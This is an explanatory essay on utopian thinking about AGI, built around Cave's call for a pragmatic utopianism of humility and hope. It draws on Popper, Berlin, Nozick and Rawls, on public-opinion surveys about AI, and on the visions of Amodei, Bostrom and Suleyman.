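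Thomas More may not have intended *Utopia* as a blueprint. Lewis, in *Where on Earth is Utopia now?*, reads the book as serious play by a man who trusted his readers to see the joke. The islanders leave butchery to their slaves because doing it themselves would spoil their image of themselves as compassionate, which is supposed to make readers suspicious. Lewis adds that this kind of writing depended on free discussion, which the Reformation soon made much harder.

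Marx, communism's founder, also disliked blueprints, which is a harder problem for the defenders and for Popper. As McManus recounts, Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future, and many of his followers insisted that socialism had to be scientific. So refusing to describe the good society in advance did not prevent the disasters. Many communists were vague about the destination but certain that history was taking them there, and they used that certainty to excuse a great deal of cruelty. Popper criticized this belief in historical destiny separately. A clear picture of the good society might therefore be safer than a vague one, because people can examine and reject it.

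McManus also reports the literary critic Fredric Jameson's worry that the utopian genre has nearly died out, replaced by bleak futures. A Strange Horizons review of Joe Davidson's *Saving Utopia* welcomes the opposite view, that utopian writing survives and helps readers.

### Conditions for trying again

These arguments leave room for a utopianism, though a fairly constrained one. It would have to meet at least these conditions:

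- **People can throw it out.** Opponents must be free to criticise the vision and to remove the government pursuing it. This is the most important condition, since most of Popper's argument depends on its absence, and it would have saved the villages in Ruvuma.
- **Its supporters proceed by steps they can check and reverse.** Where a step is irreversible, as some decisions about AGI may be, they need much wider agreement beforehand than an ordinary majority.
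- **It admits its losses.** To satisfy Berlin, a vision of life without work should say what happens to the pride people take in being needed, and accept that some of them will prefer their jobs.
- **Nobody has to be miserable now for the sake of people later.** Popper would apply this strictly. A looser version would allow ordinary costs, such as taxes, if those who pay them have a say.
- **The people who would live in it can change it.** Scott's farmers needed more than a consultation. They needed to be able to say no and stay where they were.

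The conditions conflict slightly. Levitas and Wright both saw that a vision has to be definite for people to criticise it, but a definite vision is more likely to leave out something that somebody values. Humility, which is half of Cave's answer, helps with nearly everything on the list, but it could also make a vision too vague for anyone to object to it or use it to decide which transformations to want.

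## What principles does the essay propose, and what agenda follows?

Cave describes his pragmatic utopianism as "rooted in humility and hope". This section is based on the published summary, which doesn't list the principles, the conditions for flourishing or the agenda items, so readers will need the essay itself for those. The word "rooted" suggests that humility and hope are the source of the principles rather than the full list. Cave may also mean something narrower by the two words than their ordinary senses, which this section uses.

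### Humility

Being humble about a plan can mean doubting that it will work or doubting that its goal is worth having. People often do one without the other. For example, a company might publish forecasts of its AI's future capabilities, with wide margins of error, but never consider whether anyone wants those capabilities.

Doubt about whether a plan will work would have helped in Tanzania, where officials sent farmers to land too dry to farm. Trials and honest reporting encourage this kind of doubt. Doubt about goals is harder to produce, because no trial can show that an ideal is bad if everyone involved shares it.

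The best reason to doubt goals is that old utopias now look misguided. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers secretly rig a lottery so that the citizens they consider best have the most children. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel so popular that readers founded clubs to promote its ideas, the state enlists everyone in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45. Both men were trying to describe a good society, and both were cleverer than most people. Anyone who writes a utopia in 2026 has probably made a similarly large mistake without noticing.

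A humble utopian would therefore refuse to make today's ideal permanent, for example by building an AGI to enforce a fixed list of values.

Slavery is the hardest case for this kind of humility. An abolitionist in 1800 who doubted her own values would have been easier to persuade to wait, which is what slave owners wanted. When Britain's parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and made most of the freed people keep working for them without pay for several more years. Abolitionists were right to be certain, so people can't apply the same humility to every moral belief.

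One solution is to be fairly confident about evils and much less confident about ideals. That seems sensible, but it is also roughly Popper's position, and someone who held it consistently might stop writing utopias. Cave needs to appeal to hope to explain why people should keep writing them.

### Hope

Hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain, whereas an optimist thinks it likely. A patient with a one-in-ten chance of recovery can hope without being optimistic, and that hope may lead them to accept an unpleasant treatment. McManus similarly places utopian hope between blind optimism and the inertia of people who call themselves realists. If Cave means hope in this sense, he doesn't have to predict that AGI will turn out well. He could think the odds are poor and still want people to work on improving them.

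Hope makes more sense as a response to what came after the disasters, when many people concluded that it was safer not to want very much. It can't be a lesson from the disasters themselves, because Mao's officials had plenty of it. According to Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), many of the biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every domain, yet almost no one has described a positive vision of what comes after it. That is slightly exaggerated, since Nick Bostrom has written a book on the subject, but it is still strange how few people have tried.

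A hopeful utopian would reject the view that nobody can influence what AGI does to society, and also reject a politics aimed only at avoiding disasters.

Hope becomes dangerous when the hoped-for benefit is so large that it seems to justify almost any risk. Berlin's worry about eggs and omelettes applies here too. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, someone might argue that every year of delay means 30 million more deaths, and that anyone who wants to go slowly is responsible for them.

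The argument for hurrying is weaker than it looks, even on its own terms. About eight billion people are alive, so if hurrying by a year raised the chance of killing everyone by about 0.4 percentage points, the expected deaths would roughly equal the lives saved, even without counting future generations. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so the 30 million figure can't settle whether to hurry or go slowly.

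### Do humility and hope pull against each other?

Hope and humility are compatible in principle. Hope requires some uncertainty, since people don't hope for what they are sure they will get. Humility also counts against pessimism, because anyone certain that a much better society is impossible is claiming to know a great deal.

In practice, humility and hope conflict over speed. A humble government would try a change in a few places and wait for the results. Forethought thinks the transition to superintelligence will be too fast and too large for people to muddle through. If that is right, the results may come too late to be useful, and someone with a hopeful vision will be tempted to act on it without testing it.

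They also pull apart over detail, since humility favours a loose vision and people rarely campaign for anything vague.

The career of Robert Owen, a Welsh mill owner and utopian socialist, suggests a way of handling this. In 1817 he called for eight hours of work, eight of recreation and eight of rest. In 1825 he founded New Harmony, a model community in Indiana, which failed after about two years. Workers in many countries took up the demand for an eight-hour day, and in 1919 the new International Labour Organization made it the subject of its first convention. The demand specified the hours and left people to decide how to spend their recreation, whereas New Harmony needed several hundred people to agree on how to live. One man's career is weak evidence, and the two projects differed in many other ways. Still, it seems possible to be definite about what people need and let them decide how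 to use it.

### The conditions for flourishing

Cave writes of establishing the *conditions* for flourishing, which is a smaller task than making people flourish. A government can provide clinics, safe streets and free evenings, but it can't give anyone good friends and would probably do harm if it tried. A monk and a racing driver could both flourish under the same conditions. This answers much of Berlin's objection, since such a society doesn't need a single picture of the good life.

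This doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the conditions. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten capabilities that everyone should have, including health, play, emotional attachments and control over one's environment. Her list illustrates what an agenda could contain, though nothing in Cave's summary suggests that he uses it. Even people who accepted all ten would disagree about what to pay for first.

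AGI's part in this is to "help", and how much it could help varies widely between conditions. It might do a great deal where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, as with Alzheimer's disease, but often the obstacle is something else. A cheap measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet around 100,000 people a year still die of measles, mainly because health workers don't reach all the children who need the vaccine. AGI might improve the logistics, but it wouldn't end a civil war or make a government care about a distant province.

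So a utopian agenda would need policies on money and power as well as on research. The economic policy essay published alongside Cave's is about managing disruption, which could mean only keeping people about as well off as before. A utopian could support many of the same policies but would expect more from them.

The summary is least specific about who should act. It leaves the decision to "we", so a member of parliament, a Google executive and a retired teacher could all agree with it while each waits for the others to begin.

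### An example: a shorter working week

The following example does not come from Cave. Suppose AI makes workers more productive, and a government wants them to take the gain as free time. It passes a law that shortens the standard working week as output per hour rises, with no cut in weekly pay.

If output per hour rises by a fraction *g*, workers can produce in 40 ÷ (1 + *g*) hours what used to take them 40. A gain of 25% therefore allows a 32-hour week, or four days instead of five. The table shows how long that gain would take at two rates of growth. The lower rate is fairly good for a rich country, and hardly any country has ever sustained the higher one.

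| Rise in output per hour | Hours needed for the same output | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| 60% | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| 167% | 15 | 50 | 10 |

Humility is most useful in deciding how to introduce the law. Nobody knows beforehand whether output would hold up, so the government should start with a few industries and give the law an end date. The end date matters because families would rearrange their lives around a free Friday and resist giving it back. In a 2022 British trial, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees tried shorter hours on full pay for six months, and 56 said they would continue. That is encouraging, but the organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that found shorter hours easiest.

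The table also shows that this method would be harder to use if growth were fast. At 2% growth, the government would have about a decade to run trials before the four-day week arrived. At 10%, it would have a little over two years, barely enough time to run one decent trial and debate the results.

Humility about goals counts against forcing everyone to take the same bargain. A young couple saving for a house might prefer 25% more pay, and a parent might prefer five short days to four long ones. Letting each worker choose would accommodate these differences, but a worker who is the only one in the office to take Fridays off may look uncommitted and lose a promotion, and free time is worth more when friends have it too. Many people might therefore want a four-day week only if others took it as well. A humble legislator has reason to respect what individuals choose and just as much reason to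 suspect that they would choose differently together, and humility doesn't settle which consideration should win.

Hope affects whether the government tries at all. In a 1930 essay, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years his wealthy descendants would need to work only 15 hours a week. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* observes that this hasn't quite happened. Most full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice that, although those countries have become about as rich as Keynes expected. A self-described realist would conclude that people always choose more money over shorter hours. A hopeful reformer could answer that factory workers in the 1870s often worked 60 hours a week, so hours have already fallen by a third and could fall again. The reformer's argument is stronger, but it shows only that a shorter week is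 possible. Earlier retirement or longer parental leave would use the same gain, and hope doesn't help in choosing among these options.

Humility and hope don't help much in deciding who should pay for shorter hours. If hours fall by a fifth and weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay rises by 25%, so workers receive the whole productivity gain as time. Employers get no extra profit and customers get no lower prices. That may be fair, but someone as humble and hopeful as Cave wants could still think customers should get a share.

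AI hardly speeds up some jobs, such as nursing. A hospital ward needs nurses around the clock, so if each nurse works a fifth less, the hospital needs 25% more nurses. France had this problem when its 35-hour week reached public hospitals in 2002 and there weren't enough new staff. A government could tax the industries that gained most in order to hire more nurses, or it could leave nurses on five days while office workers had four. To choose between these, a utopian agenda would need a view about fairness, which humility and hope don't provide.

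The example of a 32-hour week also stops applying if AI becomes capable enough. In one scenario from Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, as The Economist describes it, machines can do all economically valuable work at almost no cost, so employers would have no reason to pay anyone to work. A shorter week suits a period in which AI makes workers more productive, and at 10% growth that period might be short. After it, most people would need an income from something other than a job, such as taxes on the companies that own the machines or shares in those companies. They would have to secure that income without being able to threaten a strike.

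## Whose vision should count when people disagree?

Cave writes that "we must decide what transformations we want", and his "we" could mean his readers, the citizens of one country or everyone alive. These groups would probably decide differently. People within each group also disagree, so either some of them lose or they find an arrangement that accommodates their different wishes. The difficulty of finding one depends on how much they disagree, and Cave did some of the early research on this.

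### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Kanta Dihal, then his colleague at Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what the writers imagined about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
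| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against people |

Cave and Dihal think control connects each hope to its fear. For example, two women might both spend Monday in the garden, but one has ease because she can afford to stop working, while the other is obsolete because her employer no longer needs her. If they are right, some arguments about which future to want are really about who would control it.

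Dominance differs from the others because not everyone can have it. Everybody could live longer, but a country can gain power over its rivals only if they lose some.

Plots need conflict, so stories may exaggerate the fears. Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal therefore asked just over a thousand people in the UK about the eight hopes and fears, in a nationally representative survey published as *Scary Robots* (2019). They asked no further questions of people who hadn't heard of AI. The others described AI as they would to a friend, read a short definition, and then gave their views on eight claims, one for each hope or fear.

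About 42% of respondents gave a plausible description of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots. Of the eight claims, only the ones about an easier life and a longer life made people more excited than concerned. Even gratification and dominance, which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes, worried people more than they excited them.

Respondents also tended to think they had no influence over how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others thought technology would advance whatever anyone did. Many of these people wouldn't have counted themselves in Cave's "we", even if he does.

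### What Americans want now

That survey is from before most people had used a chatbot. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Making life easier got 23%, and therapy and reducing loneliness were near the bottom. Job loss was the most common fear at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves at 56%.

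These answers fit Cave and Dihal's pairs fairly well. Americans like a modest version of immortality, fear obsolescence, and have little interest in machines that would replace human company. But the most popular hope does little to help people choose a society, since a socialist and a libertarian can both want a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

Popper thought people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. Anthropic's figures can't settle whether he was right. Three fears passed 50% and no hope did, which seems to support him, but respondents could flag as many of 20 possible harms as they liked and could pick only three hopes. Anthropic also counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about a harm, and it warns against comparing the two sets of numbers.

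Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs on the tasks they thought AI did best, including research and data analysis. People evidently don't want a machine to do something just because it can, so a forecast of what AGI will be able to do can't replace asking them what they want.

For the most recent poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

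*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same of protecting workers. Only about half feel that strongly about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans care more than Democrats about growth and competition, and less about the environment.

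A government could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either survey alone. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, 27% chose slowing its development for safety and 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still prefer legal liability to slowing it down. Opinion may also have shifted in the roughly ten months between the surveys.

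It's also unclear whom Americans would let decide for them. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. AI companies did worst, at 15%, a result that doesn't favor Anthropic, which is one itself. Even independent experts, who did best, were trusted by only 43%.

Americans are about 4% of humanity, so none of this shows what "we" want in the widest sense. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 159 countries and 70 languages, but an AI conducted the interviews, and everyone interviewed already used the company's chatbot, Claude, so people who avoid AI are missing. Still, the interviews show that the same person often feels both hope and alarm, which the polls mostly miss. An Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts also fears losing the ability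 to read them unaided. Someone with such mixed feelings may choose differently between two futures from one day to the next.

### The public and the people who build AI

People also disagree because they expect different things from AI. For *The AI expectations gap*, research done at Anthropic in August, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Of the US adults, 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. More than half of the staff think AI could take over at least four-fifths of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs.

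A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives more detail on the survey's design. The researchers surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and 1,334 staff. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out, so the published percentages describe only people with an opinion. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% figure had risen to 44%.

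These questions don't cover what people want, which depends partly on what they expect. Two workers might both want a secure income. One expects AI to take over a quarter of her tasks and would like some retraining. The other expects it to take over nearly all of her own and would like an income that doesn't depend on a job. They disagree only about how much of their work AI will take over, though they may seem to want different societies. Sacher and colleagues offer some support for this. In both groups they studied, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

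Staff at an AI company may forecast better than the public, which would be a reason to listen to them about what is likely, but it wouldn't make their wishes count for more than a bus driver's. Staff and the public may also want similar things. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based partly on a survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, found that experts were far more enthusiastic than the public, but that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

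### Why a vote might not settle it

The obvious way to handle the remaining disagreement is to vote. Suppose a country is choosing among three futures:

- A: machines do most of the work and everyone receives an income.
- B: machines help, but the law keeps people in jobs.
- C: the government stops AI from advancing any further.

Three groups of equal size rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
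|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each of these rankings is understandable. Group 1 wants as much progress as possible. Group 2 values work above everything and would rather stop AI than live without jobs. Group 3 wants to stop AI, but if it can't, it would rather take the money than do work that a machine could do better.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever future the country adopts, two-thirds of the voters would prefer the same alternative.

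Suppose the country votes on two futures and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The future that enters last always wins, so the official who sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. A points system with two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because all three futures tie.

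The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet all four of the following conditions. The method must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always prevail.

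This is less damaging to democracy than it sounds. If every possible ranking were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would produce a cycle only about 9% of the time, and cycles seem to be rarer in real elections. They also can't occur if the options lie along a single line and each voter prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. Options for the speed of AI roughly fit on such a line. Since 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, the voter in the middle wants it slower, and a vote could probably establish that. Visions of a whole society differ on work, income, power and much else, so they are harder to place on a line, and cycles become more likely.

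A decision backed by a clear majority can also be unfair. Voting gives the same weight to someone who slightly prefers an option as to someone whose way of life that option would end. A national vote leaves out people abroad, though an American decision about AGI could affect all of them.

### Nozick's answer: let people leave

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, thought that people could avoid much of this by not choosing a single future. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists a few dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He thought it obvious that no one kind of life would be best for all of them, so he proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people may found any kind of community they like and leave any they dislike. A community could hold all its property in common or ban television, as long as its members had joined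 freely.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and fill it with people, but everyone in it has the same power and may move to a world of their own. If you make yourself emperor, your subjects will leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another world they would rather live in that would also last if its members were free to leave.

The condition applies to groups as well as individuals. Write *u*ᵢ(*X*) for how good life in community *X* is for person *i*. A community *A* is stable only if it contains no group *S* whose members could all do better by leaving together, that is, no *S* for which

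*u*ᵢ(*S*) > *u*ᵢ(*A*) for every *i* in *S*.

Suppose ten people run a farm and one of them, the king, does no work and takes half the harvest. The other nine would do better without him, so the arrangement is unstable. If the king were the only person who could repair the tractor, the others might give him extra, but no more than they would lose if he left. In a stable arrangement, people therefore don't have to support a king who does no work.

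Nozick's condition doesn't protect people who have little to offer. If the tractor repairs and drives itself, its owner has no selfish reason to share a community with the other nine, and could leave with the machine. AGI might put most people in the position of those nine. They would then have the right to leave any community, but no assurance that a decent one would take them in. They would have to rely on other people's kindness or own some of the machines.

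In real life, leaving is also hard. If person *i* loses *c*ᵢ by leaving, that person will stay whenever the gain from moving is smaller than *c*ᵢ. When these losses are large enough, almost any community is stable, including a miserable one, so the fact that people stay proves little. Hutterites, a Christian group, hold all their property in common. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled against former members of a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which had expelled them after they joined another church. They got no share of the colony's property, though they had worked there for years. A government could give everyone a moving grant, but it couldn't replace the friends and relatives they left behind.

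Children are a harder case still, as Nozick admitted. They don't choose the community they grow up in, and it may prefer that they never hear about the alternatives. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Children who leave school at that age can still legally move away at 18, but they are less prepared for life anywhere else. Forcing parents to keep them in school would make that freedom more real, but it would also change the community their parents chose. I doubt any rule could satisfy both sides completely.

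Somebody also has to run the framework by making sure people can leave their communities, stopping one community from conquering another, and settling disputes. Nozick wanted a minimal state to do this and little else. But a community can't always keep out the effects of its neighbours' choices. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate. Even if his town banned them from its own streets, he would still lose the long-distance work.

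Dangerous systems are a worse problem, because one careless community could harm all the others. A state that inspected every community's computers to prevent this would be far from minimal, and people would disagree about who should control it.

### Rawls's answer: fair terms for everyone

John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, started with the rules that everybody has to share. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how rich, talented or well connected they would be, or what they would believe about the good life. Someone who might turn out to be either a Catholic or an atheist has a strong reason to want freedom for both. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he added that people with different religions and philosophies could accept the same basic rules, each for their own reasons, without sharing a utopia.

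Behind the veil, a voter who didn't know whether she would love or hate work would probably reject both A and B as they stand. She might look for a fourth future, with an income for everyone and jobs for those who want them. But the veil is less useful with supporters of C who think further progress in AI could kill everyone, because forgetting who they are wouldn't settle their factual disagreement with the others.

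Rawls also thought that people behind the veil would accept economic inequality only where it made the worst-off as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi started from a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose the highest average welfare. Suppose half the people in one society have a welfare of 20 and half have 12, while in another society half have 28 and half have 8. Harsanyi would choose the second society, because its average is 18 rather than 16, and Rawls would choose the first, because its worst-off have 12 rather than 8.

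Researchers at DeepMind tested a small version of this choice. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, describe an online game in which each participant gathered wood alongside three computer players. Some players had fields dense with trees, and others had sparse ones. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could help mostly in the dense fields, which produced the most wood overall, or help the players with sparse fields. Half of the participants chose before they knew which field would be theirs.

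The team ran five versions of the study, with 2,508 participants in all. In every version, those who didn't know their position preferred to help the worse-off, whatever their politics or appetite for risk. Those who knew their position were more likely to choose whatever benefited them. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to imagine playing again in a different field. People who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to stand by their principle, even when it would now put them at a disadvantage.

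The results favour Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's, since a wish to avoid risk doesn't seem to explain the choices. They don't show that Rawls was right about justice, because people can agree on a mistaken principle. The stakes were also low, and the other players were computers.

For Cave's purposes, the greater limitation is that everyone in the game wanted wood, so the participants only had to decide how to share it. Someone who would gladly give up some wood for a stranger might still refuse to live by the stranger's religion. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a veil would help people who disagree about whether a life without work is worth living.

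### Asking the public what AI should value

A few AI companies have gone beyond polling and used public opinion to shape their systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The two organisations turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a model on it. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, it was about as capable and showed less social bias on a standard test.

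The participants agreed about most things, but the software that analysed their votes found two groups with different opinions. The groups disagreed, for example, about whether AI should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers wanted principles that both groups supported, so they left such proposals out. That is a sensible way to write rules for a chatbot, but it avoids the kind of disagreement that makes choosing a society difficult.

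Google DeepMind tried to bring people closer together instead. In a 2024 study, its researchers trained an AI mediator named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on a political question. The machine drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the machine revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion.

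That result is promising, though a 56% preference is modest. Agreeing on a paragraph is also much easier than living with a policy, and the researchers didn't test whether the agreement would last if people had to give up a job or pay a tax as a result. A mediator's choice of words could also push a group towards one side, which would matter a great deal if a government or an AI company controlled the mediator.

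In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly a thousand people from several countries to judge how its models should answer difficult questions, compared their judgements with its own written rules, and changed some of the rules. The company decided which changes to accept. None of these trials gave the public a binding vote, and none covered whether to build AGI, how quickly to build it, or who should own it.

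## How does it differ from other visions of a good future with AI?

Several people who build or study AI have published their own ideas of where it should lead. Some forecast what will probably happen, some describe a society people might like to live in, and others propose a method for reaching a better society without describing it.

Forecasts, designs and rules can fail in different ways. A forecast that a city will have half as many cars by 2040 may turn out false. Residents may hate an architect's drawing of a car-free centre, even though a drawing can't be false. A rule that residents must approve every street closure may be fair but change nothing.

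### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. He dislikes the term AGI and defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

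Amodei thinks the speed at which cells grow, a frequent lack of data, and people's laws and habits all limit what intelligence can do. But he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that the main shortage is of talent, and that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He thinks even a hundredfold might be possible, but he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

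The CRISPR example is suggestive, but it was chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. There is no list of the odd features of bacteria that clever people studied for 25 years without finding a use for them.

Amodei expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. Because he gives numbers, readers can check some of his reasoning. He observes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and says that at this pace people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. The 95% reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the present trend. He gives one reason to hope for this: very selective drugs might stop cancers early.

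Amodei also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, but he admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Countries where very few children die can't repeat that gain. Researchers also couldn't confirm within ten years that a treatment lets people reach 150. They would need a reliable biological measure of ageing instead, and he guesses that this is the most important thing missing.

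He is less confident about poverty and politics. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times richer in a decade, but he thinks sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This is a policy proposal rather than a forecast, and people outside the coalition would have little say in it.

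Cave's thesis is very close to what Amodei wrote two years earlier, that people need an inspiring vision, "not just a plan to fight fires", and hope as well as fear. But Amodei concentrates on the risks because he thinks market forces make AI's basic development, and many of its benefits, look inevitable unless something goes badly wrong. Cave also wants people to choose which transformations AI brings about. Some children still miss out on a cheap measles vaccine, which supports Cave's view, although Amodei is probably right that new medicines reach people more reliably than most inventions do.

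In January 2026 Amodei returned to the risks of powerful AI with a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses how to limit them while keeping the benefits. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei had said in 2024 that he would keep talking mostly about risks, partly because the head of an AI company who praises AI can come across as a propagandist.

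### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts roughly where Amodei's forecast ends. Bostrom supposes that technology has solved every practical problem and that people have governed themselves well enough to share the results. He asks what would then give life a purpose. He isn't predicting any of this, and he told The Independent that things could still go catastrophically wrong first.

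People have long imagined a life without effort. In the Land of Cockaigne, a popular medieval European fantasy, roasted birds flew into people's mouths and nobody had to work. That probably sounded wonderful to a hungry farm labourer, but Bostrom asks whether it would still be wonderful after a few years.

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem Bostrom describes. A retired man might jog to stay healthy, study Italian to talk to his son's wife, and cook because somebody has to. He has no job, but his days have a purpose. If a drug kept him fit, a device taught his brain Italian overnight, and a robot cooked better than he does, he could still do these things, but he would no longer need to. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy", and it would affect hobbies and family life as well as jobs.

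He thinks a good deal would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with clubs. Other people would also give them purposes, as when a grandmother wants her grandson to visit in person rather than send a robot.

This last source of purpose seems the most durable, because it doesn't depend on finding something machines do badly. If people will rely on one another for much of their purpose, anyone drawing up Cave's conditions for flourishing should worry about loneliness at least as much as about income.

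Losing a purpose also isn't always regrettable. A woman who looks after a father with dementia may find great meaning in it but would still give it up at once for a cure. Bostrom's problem becomes serious only when nearly everything else has gone well, so it is a poor reason to delay the cures that Amodei hopes for.

Cave writes about *human* flourishing, whereas Bostrom's utopia, as The Independent describes it, spans the universe and is open to any conscious being, including AI. If some AI systems can be happy or miserable, a society that is ideal for its humans might be terrible for most of the minds in it.

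### Suleyman's limits

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) focuses more on which AI systems people should build. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, wrote the essay to announce a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. He wants highly capable systems that mostly work on specific problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control.

Suleyman's main reason is that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps making itself smarter than people. Every laboratory, start-up and government that had such a system would have to keep it under control for ever. He thinks narrower systems would be easier to contain and would still bring almost all the benefits. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep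 control, and quotes Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission".

Medicine is his best example. Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and it got 85% of them right, compared with about 20% for human doctors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. Still, the gap is large, and a system like this doesn't need the ability to run a company or improve its own code.

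Suleyman's first example of a good use fits his own description less well. He promises everyone who wants one a "perfect and cheap AI companion" to help them learn, get things done and feel supported, but a system that could do all this would be fairly general. A companion also may not be what people want most, since Americans ranked reducing loneliness far below curing diseases in Anthropic's survey. Suleyman says that companions should support human relationships rather than replace them.

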